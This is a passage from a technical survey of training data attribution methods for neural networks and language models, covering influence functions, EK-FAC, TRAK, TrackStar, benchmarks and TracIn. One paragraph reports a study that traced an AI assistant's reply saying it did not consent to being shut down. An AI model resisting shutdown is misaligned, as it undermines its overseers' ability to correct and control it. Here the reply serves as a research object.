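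Researchers also usually stop training before it converges, to save computation or avoid overfitting. The gradient of $R$ is then not zero, and the loss may curve downward in some directions. A loss that lacks second derivatives at some points is easier to handle. Koh and Liang's estimates were far too large for a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, but when they rounded off the corner, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

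The usual fix for flat directions is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, replacing $H$ with $H + \lambda I$. In the original mean example, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 would shrink the estimate from −1.5 to −1. Damping hardly affects directions where the curvature is much greater than $\lambda$, but it greatly reduces movement in the flat ones.

Damping alone may not be enough if the loss curves downward steeply. Many researchers therefore also replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix,

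$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[ J^\top H_y J \big],$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and $H_y$ is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. $G$ ignores the curvature of the network itself. With the usual losses it never curves downward, so $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse, and the practical formula becomes

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

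### How well the estimates match retraining

Koh and Liang tested a damped version of influence functions on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged. For the 100 most influential examples, the estimates correlated at 0.86 with the results of removing each example and continuing training.

Larger networks did worse. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with a tiny network for classifying iris flowers, for which they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation with retraining was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered it from 0.82 to 0.56. They then moved on to image networks. The table gives the rank correlations for the 40 most influential training examples, using the test image with the highest loss:

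| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Influence estimates were generally less accurate for deeper networks, and weight decay usually, but not always, improved them. On ImageNet, the estimates' correlations with the retraining results were below 0.15, but those results were also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet network for two more passes over all the data, the loss on one test image changed by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

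This raised the possibility that the tests were partly at fault. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the experiments, starting with models that meet the convexity assumption. They also examined the metrics and procedures researchers use to validate the estimates. A 2022 reply had gone further and questioned whether retraining was the right comparison.

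### The question the formula answers

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from the initial weights, while the estimate describes a change near the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to their trained values.
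- If training stopped early, retraining also changes the model by training it further.
- The estimate is linear in $\epsilon$.
- Computers only approximate the inverse matrix.

In neural networks, the first three parts dominated. Bae and colleagues don't count these as errors, because they arise from comparing the formula with the wrong experiment. They define a different one, the proximal Bregman response function. If $\theta^s$ are the parameters at the end of training, converged or not, it is

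$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2.$$

Here $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the prediction on example $i$ has moved from the trained model's prediction. When the loss is half the squared error, $D_i$ is half the squared distance between the two predictions and does not depend on the true label. Because $D_i$ is zero at the trained parameters, they minimize the objective at $\epsilon = 0$ even if training stopped early.

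With $\epsilon = -1/n$, the function describes how the model would change if we pushed it to do worse on this example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current values. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that the damped Gauss–Newton formula gives the exact influence for this function. The result is still a first-order estimate, so it can be inaccurate when the change is large.

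The mean example shows why early stopping matters. Suppose training stopped at a prediction of 3, short of the mean of 4. Retraining to convergence without the 10 gives 2, a change of −1. This change combines +1 from finishing the training and −2 from removing the example. The response function without damping excludes the extra training and gives −2.33. The influence estimate is −1.75, again a quarter smaller in magnitude than the response function's value because of the dropped curvature.

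To compare the three experiments, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from networks trained on MNIST. The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and actual changes in test loss:

| Network | Retraining from the start | Continuing from trained weights | Response function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
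| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The match with the response function is very good, though LeNet's rank correlation was only 0.52. The match with retraining is worse than Basu and colleagues found for their small networks. One likely reason is the choice of images to remove. Removing a random image has an effect so small that random variation can hide it, whereas Basu and colleagues mostly removed the images with the highest scores. Their correlations also fell when they removed images with lower scores.

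Later work has largely accepted this reinterpretation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the response function as a remedy for the original formula's poor practical performance. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) justify influence functions differently, as an approximation to differentiating through a long training run, even without convexity (discussed in a later section).

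Bae and colleagues found that the response function can stand in for retraining when the aim is to find mislabeled examples. It is much less suitable for estimating what a model would have been like if it had never seen a certain book. The result also depends on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. The estimates seem less fragile than they looked, but they also seem to measure something less interesting than the effect of retraining.

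### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with a billion parameters, $G$ would have $10^{18}$ entries, which is too many to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoid both by calculating $s = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla f$ once for each output of interest. Scoring each training example then requires only its gradient and a dot product with $s$.

They find $s$ by repeated correction. In the method they preferred, later known as LiSSA, each step is

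$$r_j = v + \big( I - \alpha (G + \lambda I) \big) r_{j-1},$$

where $v = r_0 = \nabla f$ and $\alpha$ is a step size. After enough steps, $\alpha r_j$ approaches $s$. With one parameter, a damped curvature of 0.5, $v = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on toward 2, which is $1/0.5$. The method needs only products of the matrix with a vector, and it can estimate these from small batches of data. But it may take thousands of steps, each at least as expensive as a gradient, and it has to start again for every output.

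#### Gradient similarity

The alternative that takes the least computation is to replace $G$ with the identity matrix. The score is then the dot product of two gradients, which leaves out curvature. Suppose one direction in parameter space affects common words in almost every document and has a curvature of 100, while another affects a single fact and has a curvature of 1. If $\nabla f$ is $(1, 1)$, a document with gradient $(10, 0)$ has a dot product of 10 and one with gradient $(0, 1)$ has a dot product of 1. Dividing by the curvature turns these into 0.1 and 1, so the document about the fact scores higher.

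#### EK-FAC

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a structured approximation of $G$ called EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It involves three steps:

1. Treat each layer separately. This discards all the curvature that links one layer's parameters to another's.
2. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is the product of the layer's input activations $a$ and the signals $b$ that the backward pass delivers to its outputs. Treat $a$ and $b$ as independent, so that the layer's part of $G$ becomes $A \otimes B$, where $A$ is the average of $aa^\top$, $B$ is the average of $bb^\top$, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other.
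3. Keep the principal directions of $A \otimes B$, but measure the actual curvature along each direction from the data, and add $\lambda$. This corrects some of the error from the second step, but still ignores curvature that links one direction to another.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of $G$ has $10^{12}$ entries, while $A$ and $B$ have a million each. The approximation is fitted once and can then be used for any number of model outputs.

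Grosse and colleagues compared the estimates with the response function on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster for several outputs. Both were more accurate than gradient similarity, whose top-ranked texts for the language model had no noticeable connection to the output. These comparisons don't measure how well the scores predict the results of retraining, which would have taken too much compute to test.

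They also scored only the MLP weights, leaving out the attention layers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) gives an idea of how much accuracy this can lose. On a small language model, EK-FAC's accuracy score was 0.612 with both kinds of layer and 0.523 with the MLP layers alone.

#### What the scores showed in large language models

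Once the curvature was tractable, computing the training gradients became the bottleneck. Doing so for the whole training set would take as much computation as pretraining the model. Grosse and colleagues therefore either scored the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the output, or scanned about 10 million unfiltered texts for many outputs at once. The first method is biased toward texts that share words with the output, and the second can miss influential texts outside the sample.

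They applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One case was a reply in which an AI assistant said it did not consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential texts merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential texts were related to the reply by theme, and the top one was a science fiction passage about a lonely computer named Hal.

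Influence was spread across many texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12 to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. For every output plotted for the largest model, adding any single text would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by less than 1. The models were therefore probably not reciting a few documents in these cases.

Surprisingly, a training text had much influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. Reversing the order reduced its influence almost to zero.

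These results concern pretrained models, while the replies came from a larger assistant that had been trained further. The results may explain why the assistant could produce such a reply, but not why it produced that reply rather than another. Because the response function stays close to the trained model, Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit.

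#### TRAK and TrackStar

Another way to save computation is to shrink the gradients. Multiplying each gradient by a random matrix can reduce it from millions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) combines this with a simpler model of the network, in which the output is linear in the parameters near their trained values. Each example's gradient then serves as its features, and a classifier becomes a logistic regression.

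For logistic regression there is a standard formula for the leave-one-out effect of example $i$ on the logit of a test example $x$:

$$\tau_i = \frac{(1 - p_i)\, x^\top K^{-1} x_i}{1 - h_i}, \qquad K = \sum_j p_j (1 - p_j)\, x_j x_j^\top, \qquad h_i = p_i (1 - p_i)\, x_i^\top K^{-1} x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ contains the features of training example $i$, $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to its correct label, and $K$ is the curvature of the total loss. The denominator corrects for the curvature lost when the example is removed, which $h_i$ measures. In the example of the mean, the corresponding value is 1/4, and dividing by $1 - 1/4$ turns −1.5 into −2.

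TRAK ignores the nonlinear way a network's output depends on its parameters, and its random projection loses further information. Combining results from several trained models partly compensates for these losses. Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score, the retraining test described in the first section, partly to evaluate TRAK. By that measure, TRAK did much better than earlier influence estimates and could match a method that retrains thousands of models, while using 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

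TrackStar, the method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), also compresses the gradients, but it needs only one trained model. It estimates the curvature from the average products of the compressed gradients, in a single pass over the data. It stores compressed gradients for every candidate text and scores each output against all of them, without first filtering by shared words. The paper applies it to models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 365 million passages.

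TrackStar also scales every corrected gradient to the same length, so that a few texts with very large gradients do not dominate the rankings. This discards the size of each text's gradient, one of the three factors in the original formula. The scores can still rank texts, but they no longer estimate how much an output would change.

### Does better curvature help?

A better approximation of the curvature should give better scores. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, argue on theoretical grounds that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models. Their bound depends only on how well EK-FAC estimates the curvature along its chosen directions. It assumes that these are also the principal directions of the true curvature matrix, which EK-FAC does not guarantee. LiSSA's error, by contrast, shrinks as it takes more steps.

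Recent experiments with EK-FAC have had mixed results. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used compressed gradients from language models similar to GPT-2 and found no clear benefit from EK-FAC's third step, the eigenvalue correction. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts. They found that EK-FAC held up better than TRAK when many documents contained the same fact, although TRAK did better when only one did.

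Yu and colleagues got much larger gains by changing the loss. For a token to which the model gives probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla \big[ -\log p \big] = (1 - p) \, \nabla \Big[ -\log \frac{p}{1 - p} \Big].$$

If the model has learned a fact so well that $p = 0.99$, the factor $1 - p$ shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The document the model learned it from may then get almost no credit, much as a saturated input feature gets none from a raw gradient. Using the log-odds gradient raised the scores of the relevant documents considerably, without any change to the curvature estimate. Some of the error in influence estimates therefore seems to come from the gradients, and a more accurate inverse Hessian would not remove it.

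## Testing data attribution in language models

Leave-one-out retraining takes too much compute for language models, so researchers test influence scores in two ways that need less. In a retrieval test, they pick outputs whose responsible training examples they know, or think they know, and check how high those examples rank. In a removal test, they delete the top-ranked examples as a group, retrain, and check whether the output changes more than after deleting other examples.

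### When the tests disagree

The two tests can give opposite results. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) used FTRACE-TREx, a benchmark for finding the training texts that state a given fact. BM25, a keyword search formula, did slightly better than the best gradient-based method. It scores a text by the words it shares with the query, gives rare words more weight, and uses no information about the model.

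Park and colleagues also found that TRAK retrieved fewer of the right texts than BM25 on this benchmark. When they removed the texts TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy on the facts fell by 34%, compared with 10% when they removed BM25's top-ranked texts. Removing the texts labeled as correct in the benchmark lowered accuracy by only 12%.

Some of the labels may be wrong, but Park and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large gap. A text can state a fact without being the reason the model outputs it, for example if many other texts state it too. A text can also make a correct output more likely without stating the fact, as an article about Marie Curie's Polish childhood might for a question about where she was born. Park and colleagues therefore distinguish fact tracing, which looks for texts that state the fact, from behavior tracing, which looks for texts that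 cause the model's output. Someone who wants a source for a model's output needs fact tracing, but influence functions are meant for behavior tracing, so removing texts from the training data is a fairer test of them.

### Training with and without a property

Retrieval tests are more convincing if the researchers first check that the model learned from the supposed source. Sindlinger and colleagues did this by splitting a corpus into sentences with and without a chosen property. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another only on the sentences without the property. They kept the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property.

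The models resembled GPT-2 and saw between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The properties were four grammatical phenomena and a set of facts, each linking two entities such as Warsaw and Poland. Every test case paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the ranking used the influence on the correct sentence minus the influence on the incorrect one. The table gives the results for the largest models:

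| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Best influence method, precision in top ten | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few / all cars | 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran / Which ran girls | at most 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not / I'm playing anymore | at most 51% | lower |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / herself | 30% | 100% |
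| Facts, mixed corpus | – | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | – | 26% | lower |

K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, did best on all four grammatical phenomena. TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest throughout.

Most of the other top-ranked sentences for grammar were still relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", they included sentences like "the boy hurt his knee", which also link a pronoun to "boy". For "anymore", they included sentences with either a negation or a word like "anymore", but not both.

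The results for facts were less encouraging. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame these on scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text. Other sentences contained the relation, such as "capital of", but with a different answer or no entity at all. The precision figures are slightly too low, because only sentences with both entities count as correct. The researchers had also removed many sentences with only one entity.

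Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy surprisingly little, from 18.8% to 15.1% for the mixed corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia. By comparison, removing the sentences with words like "anymore" lowered accuracy on the use of such words from 86% to 54%, close to chance. A model can often guess a fact from typical answers or related facts, and the filter probably missed some sentences that named the entities in other ways.

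In the mixed corpus, the model trained on everything got 52 of 601 facts right that the model trained on less got wrong. The net loss was only about 22 facts, so the model trained on less must have got roughly 30 right that the other got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues explain some of these 30 by competition between answers. Without the sentences about Warsaw, for example, "Prague" could become the top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance probably matters too, because they trained each model once and the two models received the data in different orders. Some of the 52 facts may therefore not depend on the removed sentences, so the low precision for facts is weaker evidence against influence functions than the result for reflexives.

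#### Do the indirect examples matter?

Only a removal test can show whether sentences that look relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee", affect the model. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test for 15 grammatical phenomena. They trained five small models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC to score each sentence's influence. For each phenomenon, they kept the sentences that contain it, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained the models with the same initial weights and data order.

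Deleting the sentences that attribution selected lowered accuracy more than deleting random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for every phenomenon in all five models, with a median extra drop of about 12 percentage points. Deleting the sentences that BM25 selected also lowered accuracy less. The effect was specific to the phenomenon, since deleting the evidence for one lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points and on other phenomena by 0.3.

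This is some of the best evidence that influence scores find data that matters, including data nobody would have thought to look for. But the models were tiny, with 67 million parameters, and the largest drops were mostly in phenomena the models had barely learned. On one of these, accuracy was 31% before any deletion, which is worse than guessing.

### Many documents for one fact

In real training data, dozens of texts may state the same fact, among many others that only look similar. Yu and colleagues' benchmark, CATT, uses invented facts to vary these conditions one at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, which could not have learned the invented facts in its earlier training. In one task, a made-up function always returns the same made-up token. The documents about the function included tutorials, test files and cheat sheets, but none used the wording of the test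 question, "The output of f2(67) is".

If $N$ documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that a method ranks in its top $N$. With 50 facts, a random ranking would score 0.02. As $N$ rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. No other gradient-based method exceeded 0.35. Yu and colleagues then added distractors such as "The output of g2(31) is v2", which copy the question's wording but concern a different function. These reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. In a second task, which used rules for sorting objects into two queues, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32.

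If 50 documents teach the same fact, deleting one of them changes almost nothing. Even a perfect estimate of its leave-one-out effect would therefore be close to zero, and small errors can rank unrelated documents above it. But Yu and colleagues also found two faults in how the methods calculate their scores.

#### Vanishing gradients and diluted scores

The first fault is the factor of $1 - p$ from the previous section, which shrinks the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, when the model gives the correct token a high probability $p$. The factor comes from the derivative with respect to the logits $z_i$, which for a token with probability $p_i$ is

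$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p - 1 & \text{for the correct token} \\ p_i & \text{for every other token.} \end{cases}$$

As $p$ approaches 1, the probabilities of the other tokens approach 0, so every part of the gradient vanishes. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.98 and two others have 0.015 and 0.005. The gradient is then $(-0.02, 0.015, 0.005)$. The log-odds loss divides it by $1 - p$, which gives $(-1, 0.75, 0.25)$. The direction is the same, but the size no longer shrinks as the model becomes confident.

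The other fault is that the methods average over all the tokens in a document, most of which have nothing to do with the fact. Yu and colleagues also tried averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per fact and distractors, the dot product of raw gradients had a recall of 0.01. Top-token scoring alone raised it to 0.30, log-odds gradients alone to 0.35, and the two together to 1.00. Across all settings, the combination improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

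The log-odds gradients also helped in a removal test on FTRACE-TREx. When Yu and colleagues deleted TRAK's top-ranked texts and retrained the model, accuracy fell by 40% with log-odds gradients, compared with 8% with the original scores. Park and colleagues had reported a 34% drop for TRAK in the same kind of test, so part of this gain may make up for a weaker baseline. With both log-odds gradients and top-token scoring, the drop for EK-FAC grew from 30% to 46%. Top-token scoring made little difference in this test, perhaps because the useful evidence was less concentrated.

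It is a little odd that the log-odds gradient works, because the model was trained with cross-entropy, so this gradient doesn't match the update that a document would give the finished model. It may be closer to the update that the document gave earlier in training, before the model had learned the fact.

### Comparison with simpler methods

BM25 did well throughout CATT because each invented function has a unique name, which appears in both the question and the right documents. It scored perfectly on reflexives in the study by Sindlinger and colleagues for a similar reason. The correct and incorrect sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so subtracting one score from the other reduces the task to searching for a single word. The same subtraction makes BM25 less accurate on facts. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels "Paris"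 and leaves only "France", so a sentence about France alone can rank as high as one about Paris and France.

Keyword search fails when wording is a poor guide to meaning. *FASTTRACK* (2024) gives the example of a query containing a claim about the monthly visitors to a company's network. The first result from BM25, a keyword search method, supported the claim, the second contradicted it, and the third was unrelated. Paraphrasing the queries also greatly reduced BM25's precision and recall on FTRACE-TREx. Gradient-based methods can also be sensitive to form. TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities from several points in training, missed supporting examples whose questions were structured differently.

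Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, broke the overlap on purpose. They replaced names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the model learned a false fact. Their benchmark also tests whether methods can find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. In a harder version, the harmless data includes refusals of harmful requests. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B, with 1 as a perfect score:

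| Method | Facts, recall in top 50 | Unsafe data | Unsafe data with refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.236 | – | – |
| Similarity of activations | 0.552 | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.584 | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| LESS, gradients adjusted for the optimizer | 0.573 | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| EK-FAC | 0.485 | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | – | 0.827 | 0.817 |

All the attribution methods beat BM25 on facts in this model, but in an 8-billion-parameter model the dot product of gradients scored 0.226 and BM25 scored 0.313. The refusals made the attribution methods less accurate, but hardly affected the classifier, because refusals resemble unsafe examples in style and topic but teach the opposite behavior. Choosing training data by gradient similarity took 11 times the compute of random selection and improved results only slightly. In one fine-tuning test, it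 did worse than random.

Removal tests in *DATE-LM* were more favorable. Deleting the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe made the retrained model safer. Deleting the texts that attribution methods had linked to facts changed the model's answers more than the alternatives did.

Attribution should have a larger advantage for style, where there may be no keywords to find. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, tested this with models trained on Wikipedia and on old books. Their own method takes gradient steps toward and away from a generated text, then ranks training texts by how much their loss differs between the two resulting models. To compare methods, they trained the original model for one step on the 20 top-ranked texts and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed:

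| Method | Wikipedia | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Random texts | 8.9% | 42.8% |
| TrackStar | 10.3% | 60.6% |
| BM25 | 68.3% | 104.4% |
| Their method | 76.7% | 470.7% |

TrackStar was barely better than chance on Wikipedia. The measure counts changes in either direction, and it reflects how the texts would affect the finished model rather than how they affected it during training. Berdoz and colleagues therefore also retrained the book model without the top-ranked texts. Removing the texts ranked highest by their own method raised the loss the most, but they tested this on only four generated texts.

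### Agreement between methods

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods but did not assess which was right. They fine-tuned each of seven language models on five data sets and scored 1,000 documents for each combination of model and data set. The methods used gradients, the model's activations, separate text-embedding models or word overlap. Rankings from different families of methods had little in common. Even within the gradient family, the rank correlation between influence functions and plain gradient similarity was negligible.

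They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents even if their full rankings differ, and suggest that this is why different methods often do about equally well in applications.

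High accuracy in this test does not show that two methods would select the same documents, because the test fits a separate rule for each output and the rule can be reversed. A method that ranks documents in exactly the opposite order therefore counts as perfectly predictable. An accuracy of 75% means that about three quarters of document pairs are in the same order, or that about three quarters are in the opposite order. If the average rank correlation is close to zero, the order must be mostly the same for some outputs and mostly reversed for others.

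### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting data

People often want attribution to help them change a model, for instance by removing the data behind an unwanted behavior. Rosser and Lee (2026) tried this in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviors, including heavy use of bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that a method ranked highest and retrained the model.

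For almost every behavior, removing the top-ranked training examples worked no better than removing random ones, whether the ranking came from EK-FAC, activations, linear classifiers on activations (probes) or a language model as judge. Only refusal of harmful requests changed clearly. Phrases like "your feelings are valid" appeared in about 0.2% of the examples, yet removing the top 10% did not make the model use them less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the model's use of bold text either.

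Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced these behaviors, though some were weaker and refusal did not increase. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already acquired most of them in earlier training, as parts of an assistant persona that almost any fine-tuning brings out. If so, no ranking of the fine-tuning data could have passed the test. In a comment on their post, a reader reports an attempted replication in which the model scored 69% on one measure before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the post.

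The methods did better when the source was known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest:

| Method | Risky advice among the removed examples | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
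| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC, the only gradient-based method in the table, was barely better than random removal. It found slightly more of the risky advice than the comparison of activations did, but removing the examples it selected had much less effect. Probes also worked in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. During further training, OLMo 2 7B had begun to comply with some harmful requests that it used to refuse. Retraining without the examples that a probe had flagged significantly reduced this behavior.

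Deletion may also be the wrong way to use influence scores. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. For each of four models, they tried deleting the selected examples, which made up 2.5% of the data, doubling their weight, and rewriting their responses. Deleting and doubling had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights gave no consistent pattern either. Rewriting the responses to decline made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to answer made the models decline less often. Both effects were clearly larger than those of rewriting random examples.

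They found much the same for refusing harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The table gives the model's score on HarmBench, a safety test on which the unmodified model scored 0.841. The influential examples are the ones that should encourage refusal:

| Change | Influential examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
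| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Influence functions predict the effects of small changes in the weight of training examples, so deleting examples and doubling their weight are the closest tests of that prediction. Both gave poor results, and doubling the weight of examples that should encourage refusal even lowered the score. One likely reason is that if many other examples teach refusal, the model still learns it after a few are deleted, whereas rewriting those few adds examples that teach the opposite.

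The success of rewriting supports the weaker claim that influence scores find examples where changing the content has a large effect. Many of the selected examples did concern unanswerable questions, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Choosing examples by how strongly the model's activations represented unanswerability worked about as well for making models decline less, but clearly worse for making them decline more. Luo and colleagues think it did worse at the latter because many of those examples already contained a refusal, which left little to rewrite.

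## Training order, chance and stages of learning

An influence function uses only the weights from the end of training. If a text appears twice in the training data, once near the start and once near the end, both copies get the same score, because the formula doesn't account for when each copy was used. This is a serious omission for language models, because developers often train them on each text only once and usually train them in stages on different kinds of data.

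A model with one parameter is enough to show that timing matters. Suppose the model's prediction starts at 0, and it trains on the examples 10, 2 and 10 again. The loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.5, so each step moves the prediction halfway to the example. The last column compares the final prediction with what it would have been if the model had skipped that step:

| Step | Example | Prediction after the step | Change at the step | Effect on the final prediction |
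|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.75 | +3.25 | +3.25 |

The first copy of 10 moved the prediction further than the second did, but each later step halved its effect. At the final prediction of 6.75, both copies have a gradient of −3.25, so an influence function assigns them the same influence.

Training in stages also makes influence functions harder to apply, as Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. Using the combined data from two stages to compute how a first-stage example affected the final model assumes that the final weights are optimal for all of that data. This assumption may not hold, because the model may have partly forgotten the first stage.

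### TracIn

TracIn adds up the changes at the individual steps, like the fourth column of the table. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, define the influence of a training example $z$ on a test example $z'$ as the total drop in the loss on $z'$ over the steps that used $z$. To first order, this is

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \nabla L(z, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z', \theta_t),$$

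where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$, $b$ is its size and $\eta_t$ is the step size. If each step uses one example, the exact drops for all training examples add up to the total fall in the test loss during training. This is a form of completeness, with the untrained network as the baseline.

The full sum requires the weights at every step, so the practical version uses only a few checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. It scores every example at every checkpoint, as if the model had used each example once between consecutive checkpoints. This again discards the order in which the model used the examples. Pruthi and colleagues see that as an improvement in one sense, because a different run would use a different order.

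"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" tested its method, TracIn, on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the training labels. It ranked the images by their influence on their own loss, and this influence should be high for a mislabeled image. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. All the methods used only the network's last layer. An early checkpoint was better for finding mislabeled deer and frogs, and a later one was better for trucks, probably because the network learned these classes at different times.

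TracIn doesn't account for how later training changes an example's effect. In the small example, it credits the first 10 with 5, although skipping that step would have lowered the final prediction by only 1.25. This can be an advantage when the data contain many copies of a fact. Removing one copy hardly changes the model, but TracIn still credits each copy for the training steps that used it.

### Following an effect to the end of the run

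Unrolled differentiation estimates the last column of the table. It treats the training run as one long calculation and differentiates through it. If the model skips example $z$ at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps, an output $f$ changes by approximately

$$\eta_s\, \nabla f(\theta_T)^\top \left[ \prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k) \right] \nabla L(z, \theta_s),$$

where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step $k$. The product in brackets carries the change through the rest of the run. For the first 10, the formula gives $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (-10) = -1.25$, which is exactly right.

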